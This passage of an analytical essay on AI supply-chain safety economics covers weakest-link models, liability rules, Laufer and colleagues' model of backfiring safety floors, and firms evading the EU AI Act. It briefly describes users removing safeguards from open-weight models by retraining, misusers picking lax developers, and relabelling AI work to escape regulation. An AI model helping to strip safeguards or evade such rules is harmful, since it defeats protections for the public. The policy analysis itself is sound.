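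A firm acting alone wants the level *x* at which 10e^(−*x*) equals its cost *c*, so *x* = ln(10/*c*). This gives 2.30 for the big company, 1.61 for the cloud firm and 0.69 for the small firm. All three settle at the small firm's level of 0.69, and reliability is 0.50.

The best effort level for the three firms together is higher. A year without a leak is worth 30 to them, and raising everyone's effort by one unit costs 8. Setting 30e^(−*x*) = 8 gives an effort of about 1.32 and a reliability of 0.73. The table compares two safety floors, which are minimum levels of effort that a regulator might require.

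| | No rule | Floor of 2.0 on the big company and the cloud firm | Floor of 1.32 on the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Big company's payoff | 4.31 | 3.00 | 6.01 |
| Cloud firm's payoff | 3.61 | 1.00 | 4.69 |
| Small firm's payoff | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Sum of payoffs | 9.45 | 5.53 | 11.43 |

The floor on the two larger firms lowers their combined payoff by almost 4 and makes nobody safer. The floor on the small firm reaches the social optimum, but it lowers that firm's payoff by 0.8, or about half. The larger firms gain 2.8, so they could compensate the small firm and still be better off. In principle they could arrange this by contract without a regulator, but they would need to check that the small firm had made the effort, and they might not know that it was the weakest link.

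Adding a fourth firm with a cost of 8 would cut reliability from 0.50 to 0.20, while adding one with a cost of 2 would not change it. Reliability in this model therefore depends less on the number of firms in the supply chain than on their costs.

The same two floors have quite different effects if efforts combine in another way. The next table uses the same firms, values and costs and changes only the formula for *F*.

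| Reliability | Weakest link | Total effort | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Floor of 2.0 on the big company and the cloud firm | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Floor of 1.32 on the small firm | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

With total effort, the big company would provide 2.30 by itself. If the small firm has to provide 1.32, the big company cuts its own effort by the same amount. Reliability stays at 0.90, and expensive effort has replaced cheap effort. In the best-shot case the big company stops altogether, because a reliability of 0.73 for nothing is worth more to it than 0.90 at a cost of 2.30. The floor that works best against the weakest link makes the system less safe here. (The best-shot figures assume that the big company does the work when there is no rule. The cloud firm could do it instead, with a reliability of 0.80.)

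These are toy numbers. Real firms also bargain over price and revenue, so a floor can backfire in other ways, as in the game between a developer and a specialist in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Still, a regulator who mistakes one case for another could easily do harm.

The minimum is also only an approximation. If attackers try each firm separately and their chances of success are independent, the system's reliability is the product of the firms' reliabilities. If three firms each have a 0.90 probability of keeping thieves out, the probability that all three do so is only 0.73. Adding firms then lowers security even if they are all equally careful, and improving any one of them helps a little.

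### Protecting the system or insuring against its failure

A firm that doubts its partners can also prepare for failure. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, let each player divide its spending between protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, and self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces the loss. Unlike protection, which depends on what every player does, self-insurance works regardless of what the others do.

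Suppose the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 2, and full self-insurance, such as backups, costs 4. Protection is cheaper if everyone chooses it. In the weakest-link game, however, it beats self-insurance only if the least careful player protects at more than 75% of the maximum. Below that level, everyone does better to self-insure and stop protecting.

Large groups make this worse, because a single player who gives up on protection undermines everyone else's. If each player has a 1% chance of giving up, the chance that at least one does is 3% with three players and 63% with a hundred. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that even a slight rumour of one defection could push a large group into self-insurance.

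A hospital might self-insure by keeping nurses available by phone in case its chatbot fails. This is sensible and also protects patients, but backups don't help patients whose records a thief has already copied. The hospital's cheapest option may therefore leave others to bear much of the harm.

### Why strict liability fails and due care works

A regulator could let firms choose their own level of effort and hold them strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm whether or not they were careful. Varian finds that this can work with total effort, where the actor with the lowest cost should do all the work, but generally fails in the weakest-link case.

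Suppose the law makes the small firm compensate the other two in full for any leak. The other two then receive 10 whether or not a leak happens, so they gain nothing from effort and stop making any. The lowest effort is now zero, which makes a leak certain, so the small firm has no reason to make an effort either. Reliability falls from 0.50 to zero. Real compensation is rarely complete, so reliability would still fall, but by less.

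Under a due-care standard, a court sets a required level of care, and only a firm that falls short of it pays for the others' losses. Varian proves that if the court chooses the socially best level, it is a stable outcome for every firm to meet it. In the example, a small firm just below 1.32 would be responsible for all three firms' losses. More effort would save it about 8 per unit and cost 5, so it moves up to the standard. It goes no further because extra effort achieves nothing while the others are at 1.32. The larger firms still bear their own losses when everyone meets the standard, so they have no reason to reduce their effort. The standard also gives the firms a common target, which is useful when many levels are stable.

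Strict liability fails here because the compensation goes to actors who also need to be careful. A fine paid to the state would avoid this. If the state fined the small firm 8.75 after every leak, the firm would choose 1.32 on its own, and the larger firms would still want to match it.

This limits what Varian's result means for AI law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. A patient who claims compensation under the directive can do very little to secure the chatbot, so the prospect of compensation hardly weakens security. The problem is more serious in contracts between firms. If the small firm promised to cover all of the hospital's losses, the hospital would have less reason to protect its passwords.

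Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions takes an approach closer to due care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that in some discrimination cases the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. A court can do this only if it can find out what each firm did and what it should have done. That may be the hardest part of a case involving a fine-tuned model whose behaviour has no clear origin.

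### How attackers choose

The weakest-link case assumes that failure comes at the weakest point. This is reasonable for a dyke, because water spills over the lowest point, but a human attacker has to find the weak supplier and think the attack is worth the effort.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study an attacker and a defender who simultaneously divide their forces among targets, with the larger force winning each target. If losing one target brings down the whole network, the attacker strikes a single target at random. If the attacker has to take every target, any attack covers all of them. In a laboratory experiment they describe, attackers facing a weakest-link network chose a single random target more than 80% of the time. Protecting only the supplier that looks most exposed is not enough in a weakest-link network, because the attacker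 may well choose another.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009) considers an attacker who repeatedly finds and attacks the weakest point of one defender's system. The defender doesn't know in advance which point that is. It can protect everything at the start, or it can wait and repair the places that are attacked. The paper shows that waiting is sometimes rational, even when good defences are available, because it avoids spending money on defences that no attacker would have tested. Waiting makes less sense if repairs are much more expensive later.

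Their argument suits losses that are small and frequent, such as payment card fraud. It suits AI supply chains less well because some losses can't be undone, and the firm that suffers an attack may be unable to fix a weak point that belongs to a supplier. The hospital might learn from a leak that its supplier's supplier was careless, or it might never find out where the data escaped.

Herley (2016) raises a more basic objection in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Most internet users come to no harm, although most of them ignore most security advice. If every weak point led to a break-in, nearly everyone would be a victim. He argues that criminals who want money must earn more from an average attack than it costs them, including the cost of finding good victims and turning access into cash. Suppose one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker must succeed in one attack in 20 to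 make a profit. The attacker then needs signs that are about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among other users. Such signs are hard to find, so most weak points go unused.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) concludes that someone who attacks internet users in bulk faces a defence that depends on the users' combined efforts. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than it would earn. Each user who takes some care makes bulk attacks less profitable.

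Herley accepts that weakest-link reasoning still applies if the target is enormously valuable or an attack costs almost nothing. The weights of a leading AI model are worth a great deal to a rival developer or a foreign state. AI may also reduce the cost of attacks, since much of the labour that made tailored attacks expensive in Herley's examples was research and writing, which language models do cheaply. Turning access into money would still be difficult, so cheaper attacks would probably bring only some crimes closer to the weakest-link case.

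### Layers

Hoepman objects in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that properly designed systems are not chains. An aeroplane can land after one engine fails. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm. A company's network may have a firewall, software that looks for intruders, and antivirus programs on each computer. Hoepman suggests thinking of security as a wall that people shoot at, where an attacker usually needs several holes to get through.

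This is a good description of how engineers try to build secure systems, but a less reliable one of supply chains, which nobody designs as a whole. Layers of security help only if an attacker has to get through them to reach the same target. The hospital's alarm doesn't go off when somebody copies patients' conversations from the small firm's computers.

The safeguards must also fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques do, since developers often combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three checks each miss a dangerous answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same errors.

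Suppose the big company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the small firm adds a filter and the hospital uses an AI tool to review conversations. If the filter and the review tool both run on the big company's model, one misunderstanding about chest pain could get through all three layers, even though they belong to different organisations. Adding more products built on the same model would add little protection.

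### A lax component and a lax alternative

People use "weakest link" for two situations that need different remedies. In the first, a careless actor inside a supply chain endangers the product (a lax component). In the second, a malicious user can choose a lax supplier instead of a stricter one (a lax alternative).

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks show how an attacker can get in through a component. Fireworks provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks's research machines. From there they reached Fireworks's development machines and obtained customers' data. The software company Notion said the breaches had affected some of Notion's own customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks, let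 alone its cloud provider. The attack does not show that the provider was careless or lightly regulated, so it isn't by itself evidence of an exploitable gap.

When one component is poorly secured, the organisations that suffer are often in the same supply chain, so they have a reason to fix the problem and some means of doing so. A hospital, for example, can demand better security from a small supplier or switch to another. A minimum safety standard for the careless firm can also protect everyone else.

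None of this works when people can turn to a lax developer instead. Suppose nine of ten model developers monitor their users and refuse to help with scams. A scammer goes to the tenth. This doesn't make the hospital's chatbot less safe, but the strict developers cannot fix the problem by contract because the lax developer is not their supplier. Stricter minimum requirements for the nine would do little to stop this scammer, although they may stop less determined ones.

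Grossklags and colleagues describe a related situation, the "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected player. Each player tries to stay just ahead of the weakest, so the basic version of the game has no stable set of fixed choices. But if protection can stop the attack completely and costs no more than self-insurance, all players choose full protection to avoid being the easiest victim.

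A lax AI supplier faces no such pressure. The scammer's victims are strangers to it, and it may even gain a customer. Only its reputation, its conscience or the law would lead it to raise its standards. This makes a lax alternative harder to deal with than either of the games that resemble it.

The alternative also has to be good enough for the purpose. Open-weight models matter here because users can run them without a supplier monitoring them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on the best closed models still keep the newest abilities from malicious users for that period, but they do very little to prevent misuse for tasks that older models already do well.

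Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions about practical biology that could bear on weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Someone looking for such help could already get it elsewhere, so the release probably added little to what was available.

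That reasoning is fair for a single release, but every developer can use it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies could still deploy dangerous ones. It also criticises OpenAI's safety framework for accounting for competition in a way that makes the company more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities. If each developer compares itself with the laxest existing model, standards can only fall. A rule that applied to all developers, including those abroad, would remove the excuse.

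### Which case fits which AI risk

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) treat shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, basic safety measures in every country as a weakest-link problem, and technical breakthroughs as a best shot. They argue that the weakest link matters because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, as a disease can spread from the country where it starts. This is plausible for a stolen or freely available model that can do great harm, but much less so for a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice, because that harm falls mostly on the hospital's patients.

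#### Stolen model weights

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest weakest-link risk, because a thief needs only one copy and the owner can't take it back. The links are the organisations that hold the full weights or can access them, such as the developer and the cloud firm that runs the model. A labelling contractor is not a link, and neither is a hospital that only sends the model questions over the internet. A long supply chain can therefore have few links for this risk, and a developer can reduce the number further by keeping fewer copies.

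Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender suggests that the protection needed depends on which side has the lower cost relative to its stake. If the defender does, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough protection to deter it. If the attacker does, the defender must do everything it can and still faces attacks. A state that badly wants a leading model might well be an attacker with this advantage.

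Layers of security inside each organisation make theft harder, but a well-guarded developer can't make up for a careless cloud firm. EU rules make the developer responsible for protecting the most capable models, and the developer has to pass that duty on to the cloud firm by contract. This should work if the developer can inspect the cloud firm's security, but less well if it has to rely on the firm's promises.

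#### One careless open release

In some cases, safety depends on every capable developer refraining from something. The economist Scott Barrett calls this "mutual restraint" and gives the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example. AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to AI. Mutual restraint resembles the weakest-link case because the least restrained developer decides the outcome. If twenty developers could each release a dangerous model, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 64%.

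An open-weight release is also hard to correct. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can repair or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that users of an open-weight model can switch off separate safety tools and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Other people may then share the altered copies, often across several countries.

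A careless release is a weak link only if the model adds a serious new danger. Most open releases don't, and they benefit research and firms that cannot afford a closed model. Releasing a model no more capable than those already available changes little. Only the developers of the few models at or near the frontier need to show restraint, and they are far fewer than the developers that publish models.

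#### Monitoring for misuse

Which case fits monitoring depends on what the misuser wants. Against fraud and spam, security depends mostly on the total effort of all providers. Each provider that catches some of the scammers raises their costs, and a scam with thin profits may collapse before every provider has good monitoring. Monitoring at one company can therefore help even if another company does none.

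A single unmonitored model may be enough for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as one with a biological weapon. Open-weight models are the obvious gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot see how people use such a model after release, so they cannot know when someone retrains it for harm. It adds that running and retraining the largest ones takes money and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that many users will likely lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the greater concern. Monitoring of closed models probably stops many of the less skilled or less motivated users, but few of the highly motivated ones.

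Inside one supply chain, monitoring is closer to a best-shot problem than a weakest-link one. The developer, the small firm and the hospital may each see part of a suspicious conversation, and only one of them needs to raise the alarm. But each may rely on the others to do it. In that case, a duty on whichever of them has the best view would help more than a light duty on all of them.

#### Safety research

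Research comes closest to the best-shot case. If one laboratory finds a dependable way to stop a model from deceiving its users, nobody else needs to find it. AI Impacts compared the technical problem of making advanced AI safe to defending the Earth against asteroids, which one capable country could do for everyone. A country with weak research does not hold the others back, so requiring the same research effort everywhere would achieve little. The larger worry, which Hirshleifer raised, is that too little gets done because everyone hopes somebody else will pay.

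The comparison with asteroids holds only until the research is finished. One country can protect everyone by deflecting an asteroid, but a safety method protects people only where developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety research makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep it to themselves. Even a published method may be too expensive for a small developer or make its product slower. Protection against the most dangerous uses therefore still depends on the last developer to adopt a method, even though discovering it depends on the best laboratory.

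## How regulating one actor changes the safety effort of another

A safety rule for one firm in an AI supply chain can change how much safety work the other firms do. Suppose a small firm builds a chatbot on a big company's model, and a regulator requires the chatbot to reach a certain level of safety before hospitals can use it. The big company may then do less safety work itself, because the small firm has to make up the difference.

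Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari study this problem with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. They show that, in the model, a weak rule for the small firm alone can leave the product less safe than no rule would. Stronger rules for both firms can make the product safer and both firms better off. They warn against reading these results as measurements of real regulation.

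### The four steps of the game

The game has two players, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for one market. In the hospital example, these are the big company and the small firm. Each can spend money on safety and on performance, but the simplest version leaves performance out. The game then goes as follows:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist or both.
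2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level *β*₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *β*₁ and sells the product.

The specialist can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it, so *β*₁ is never below *β*₀. Customers pay more for a safer product, which brings in revenue of *rβ*₁. The developer receives a share *δ* of this and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The payoffs are:

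- developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²
- specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The parameters *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Either firm can refuse to take part, and then both get nothing. A rule backfires if final safety, *β*₁, is lower with the rule than without any rule.

### How a weak floor lowers safety

The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally.

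The specialist moves last. It earns 0.5 from each unit of safety, and the cost of a further unit is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25. Without a floor, it adds this amount whatever the developer has done, so each unit the developer adds raises final safety by a full unit. The developer faces the same costs and benefits and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

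Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.38 for the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this floor, at 0.50. But if the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to reach 0.38 by itself. The developer then receives half of 0.38, which is 0.19. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it had before, so it stops investing. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.19 − 0.1444 = 0.0456, but this is still better than leaving the market. The specialist has raised its effort by 0.13 and the developer has cut its effort by 0.25, so final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

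The floor has this effect because the specialist does less when the developer does a little more, so the product's safety stays at 0.38. Without a floor, the specialist would add the same amount of safety to whatever it received, and the developer's extra work would make the product safer.

In this example, a floor on the specialist of up to 0.375 has no effect. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises it. "Weak" therefore means weaker than what the firms would do anyway. The title of Yildirim's (2026) article, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad, because many weak floors in the model make no difference and a weak floor on the developer alone never lowers safety.

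### Floors that help both firms

If instead the developer has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1.0, each firm contributes 0.5, at a cost of 0.25, and receives revenue of 0.5. Each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and final safety doubles. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
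| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.1900 | 0.0456 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the developer | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.1706 | 0.2525 |
| Floor of 1.0 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A rule can help the firms it restricts because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. Without the rule, both firms therefore do less safety work than would be best for the two of them together.

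Suppose the two firms try to fix this without a regulator by promising 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the specialist does better to stop at 0.75, which gives it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it would have had with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it invests only 0.25. Regulation solves the problem by acting as a commitment device, which removes the option of breaking the promise. Laufer and colleagues point out that both firms would even be willing to pay something for the regulation.

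The table also shows that the developer gains from the two floors but would gain much more from a floor of 1.0 on the specialist alone. It would then invest about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist in the market, and take all of the profit. A developer that calls for regulation might therefore want rules for its customers but not for itself.

Common rules can also help competing firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a separate model in which rival AI firms sometimes support industry-wide rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Those firms want to stop their rivals from racing ahead, whereas the developer here wants its own customer to complete the safety work.

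### What the theorems prove

As in the worked example, with safety alone and these cost formulas, every revenue split that gives both firms a share has some weak floor on the specialist that makes the product less safe. If the floor is exactly at the level the firms would reach without one, the developer can do slightly less, and the specialist will make up the difference because it still makes a profit. The developer then gets the same revenue at a lower cost. A floor just below that level is almost as good for the developer, and it leaves the product slightly less safe.

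The full model adds performance, and here the result depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. A firm that adds performance *x* and safety *y* pays *ax*² + *by*² + 2*kxy*. If *k* is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, for instance because a cautious chatbot refuses useful questions. If *k* is negative, each makes the other cheaper. Let *p* and *s* be the revenue from a unit of performance and a unit of safety. The theorem on backfiring requires that, for both firms,

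*k* < min(√(*ab*), *as*/*p*, *bp*/*s*).

Under this condition, regulating only the specialist backfires for some safety floor just below the unregulated level of final safety. The condition ensures that both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation. If *a* and *b* are 1 and customers value both qualities equally, *k* must be below 1. If customers pay four times as much for performance as for safety, *k* must be below 0.25.

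The theorem on mutual benefit has a slightly stricter condition, which is that the absolute value of *k* must be below the same limit. If so, both firms gain when the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above the developer's unregulated safety level and raises the floor on final safety by twice as much. When safety and performance reinforce each other strongly enough, the market may already reward firms for investing in both, and the extra rule might make the product safer without benefiting the firms.

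Both theorems prove that floors with these effects exist, but not how common such floors are or how large the effects would be. They also have little bearing on risks that customers don't pay to avoid. If the market rewards only performance, the firms invest nothing in safety, so no floor can reduce their investment. It is therefore more plausible that a floor would reduce the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice, which hospitals care about, than that it would make the chatbot more useful to someone planning a biological attack on strangers.

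### If the firms can renegotiate

The example fixes the revenue split at half each, but the two firms could change it in response to a new rule. If they chose the split that maximizes their combined payoff, the floor of 0.38 would no longer backfire. The developer would get slightly less than 48% of the revenue, and at that share, investing nothing would lose it more revenue than it would save. It would therefore keep investing, and final safety would stay at 0.50.

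A floor of 0.49 still lowers final safety, but only from 0.50 to 0.49. The revenue split that is best for the two firms together gives the developer about 88%, and each firm contributes 0.245 to safety.

Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern when they include performance. They simulated 49,686 games and tried three standard ways of choosing a split. Some floors backfired under all three, but they covered a narrow range and had modest effects on safety. A wider range of floors benefited both firms. Backfiring therefore looks like a smaller danger than the 0.38 example suggests, at least where firms can easily renegotiate, which a small chatbot firm that buys access at a large developer's standard price probably can't do.

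Firms that can renegotiate their contracts could also agree on safety levels directly and let a court enforce them, so they may not need regulation as a commitment device. The paper acknowledges that a simple revenue split is not the best possible contract, and it describes regulation as a more complex contract that the state supplies. A private safety contract would work only if each firm could check the other's safety work.

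### How much depends on the other assumptions

#### Safety as a single number

Real safety work is less interchangeable than in the model, where the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer handles training, general testing and safeguards, while the software company handles clinical tests, human review and monitoring for errors. He observes that the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model.

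This is a good reason to regulate both firms, but it doesn't fit the model well. If the specialist can't replace the developer's work, a strict floor on the finished product would drive the specialist out of the market unless the developer did its share of the safety work. The developer would then lose its revenue too, so it would have less reason to free-ride. Free-riding is a greater danger if the regulator tests only what the specialist can fix, because the product could pass every test while the developer neglected something else.

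#### Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

The model also assumes that the specialist's work never makes the product less safe. But according to a footnote in the June 2025 version of the paper, fine-tuning for performance can weaken safety, especially when the AI model's weights are open.

Suppose fine-tuning destroys half of the developer's safety work and nothing else changes. The developer then invests less even without a rule, because less of its work reaches the customer. The largest drop that a weak floor could cause in the example shrinks from 0.125 to about 0.03. Backfiring matters less, and there is a stronger argument for testing the product after the specialist changes it.

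#### Perfect enforcement

In the model, a firm that stays in the market always meets its floor. Real regulators have to rely on tests and know less about products than the firms do. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only how an AI system behaves on a limited number of test cases. They prove that a scheme of fees and licences can keep every non-compliant firm out of the market without excluding any compliant one only if a random mixture of non-compliant systems always counts as non-compliant too.

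Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule allows a medical chatbot to make errors in at most 5% of answers about adults and at most 5% of answers about children. One model has error rates of 1% for adults and 8% for children, and another has the reverse, so both fail. But a firm that picks one of them at random for each question has an average error rate of 4.5% for each group, so it passes without improving either model.

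A strict safety floor can backfire if enforcement is weak. If the official floor on the specialist is 0.6 but a product with a true safety level of 0.4 can pass the tests, the developer invests nothing in safety and final safety is 0.4. A regulator comparing the official floor with current practice would wrongly expect safety to improve.

#### A developer that can rely on its customers

The developer cuts its effort because it knows that the specialist will comply. Suppose the developer thinks the specialist might ignore the rule and add its usual 0.25. With a floor of 0.38, the developer would cut back only if it was more than 96% sure of compliance. With a floor of 0.45, it would need to be only about 40% sure, because it would gain more from cutting back.

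The same calculation applies to a developer that sells one model to many similar specialists, only some of which are subject to the floor. The developer would reduce its safety effort if the regulated specialists made up more than 96% of its market in the first case, or more than about 40% in the second. Chatbots for hospitals in one country are a tiny part of a large developer's market, so a weak rule for them would hardly change the underlying model. The rule could still lead the developer to drop work that only medical customers need, such as testing whether the model gives correct drug doses.

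Competition between developers might also help. Laufer and colleagues suggest that specialists would prefer to buy from a developer that had already invested enough in safety. For this to work, specialists would need to be able to compare models' safety and switch suppliers cheaply.

### The case for duties at both ends

Laufer compares a rule that covers only specialists to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. Suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant has to do a final inspection.

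In the worked example, cost is another reason to set safety floors for both firms. Together, the two floors bring final safety to 1.0 and leave each firm with a profit. A floor on the specialist alone can also achieve 1.0, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. A floor on the developer alone would have to be 0.75 to achieve the same result, and the developer would then make a loss and refuse to take part. Because each further unit of safety costs more than the last, splitting the work equally between the two firms costs less.

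However, regulating both the developer and the specialist can still backfire if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 on the developer and 0.45 on the specialist, the developer does only the required 0.1, and final safety falls to 0.45. In this example, the regulator can prevent backfiring by setting the developer's floor at 0.25, the level it would choose without regulation. The developer would then do no more safety work than in an unregulated market, but the regulator would need to find out what that level was.

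The two duties also have to concern the same kind of safety. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer could meet its duties on very large risks and still leave the quality of medical advice to its customers.

Other writers on AI policy put more weight on choosing the right target. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) argues that a policy is likely to work better the more precisely it identifies a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and impact. Laufer, however, argues in *Fast Company Middle East* that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm miss how a rule for one company changes what the others do.

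The small firm or the hospital is probably best placed to check advice about chest pain, and the model doesn't contradict this. But it does imply that before regulating the small firm alone, a regulator should check whether the developer is already doing useful safety work that it might then stop doing. If so, the regulator can either require the developer to continue or set the small firm's minimum standard well above current practice. Otherwise, there is little developer effort for the rule to reduce.

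### No test on real firms so far

Nobody appears to have tested whether the backfiring effect occurs among AI companies, and no published reply seems to examine the model in detail. Laufer and colleagues used no data. They propose several extensions, including competing developers, competing specialists and more than one regulator. Adding regulators matters most for regulatory fragmentation, because the current model has only one and doesn't let firms choose which country's rules apply to them.

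The paper offers comparisons with other industries instead of data. One concerns CompuServe and Prodigy, two American internet companies in the 1990s. CompuServe did not moderate its users' posts, and a court found that it was not liable for them. Prodigy employed moderators, and another court held it liable because it moderated. Congress then passed Section 230, a law that protects internet companies from much of this liability, partly out of concern that the two rulings would discourage moderation. This shows that a badly designed rule can punish care. But the rulings discouraged moderation by attaching liability to it, whereas the developer in the model cuts its effort because somebody else has to do the work.

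The paper's other comparison, Amazon's use of outside delivery firms, is closer. Investigations have documented fatal crashes involving these firms, along with Amazon policies that put pressure on them. Amazon denies liability, arguing that the contractor is responsible. A powerful upstream company can leave safety to smaller firms with duties of their own, much as the developer does. The paper also discusses Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that gave app-based drivers modest minimum benefits but classified them as contractors. The platforms spent record amounts campaigning for it, which fits the idea that a large firm may welcome a weak rule. Neither case shows that safety fell because a regulator set a minimum standard.

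A proper test would measure a developer's safety work before and after a weak rule for its customers took effect, and compare it with similar work the rule did not affect. For example, researchers could track how thoroughly developers test medical answers when rules for medical chatbots begin, using legal or financial answers as a comparison. They would need details of internal testing that developers rarely publish. A fall in the developer's effort would not by itself show that the rule had backfired, because the specialist might have added more than the developer took away.

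## Moving or relabelling AI work to escape stricter rules

A firm can also respond to a safety rule by rearranging its work so that the rule no longer applies. This is regulatory arbitrage if the substance of the work stays the same. The firm might relabel its product or move part of the work abroad. Suppose the small firm that sells the hospital chatbot hires a nurse outside the EU, who reads each of the chatbot's answers and sends patients her own version. The firm could then argue that patients in France receive a nurse's advice rather than the output of an AI system.

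In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU's AI Act for ways firms could move or relabel AI work to escape stricter rules. They call such moves "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a move only if it complies with the letter of the Act, works against its purpose and benefits the firm.

Firms move or relabel AI work to avoid the cost of compliance. Some estimates put this cost as high as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or up to 17% on top of development costs. For a product that costs €2 million to develop, 17% is €340,000. These are upper limits, and a firm that already tests and documents its products well would probably pay less. Fines under the EU AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, which gives firms a reason to look for ways around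 the Act that still comply with its wording.

### Three ways out of the AI Act

#### Leaving the law's scope

The nurse is an example of leaving the law's scope. An easier way to do this is to put ordinary software between the AI and the user. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a firm could wrap its AI in such software and say the product isn't an AI system. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing". Seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to create mutant crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

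Having a nurse read the chatbot's answers would be a weak defence. According to its preamble, the Act covers foreign systems partly to prevent circumvention. Paying her to read every answer might also cost more than complying. If she read them carefully, the chatbot could become safer, but Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too much on AI advice.

#### Using an exemption

The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and development, and the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label a project as research while knowing that the data or models might later end up in its products. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

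Developers could use the open-source exemption in the same way. A developer might publish a model that needs hardware few others can afford, and so get lighter duties while giving little to other firms. This is hard to tell apart from honest use of the exemption, because a company might build and publish an enormous model for reasons unrelated to avoiding rules.

#### Choosing a lighter category

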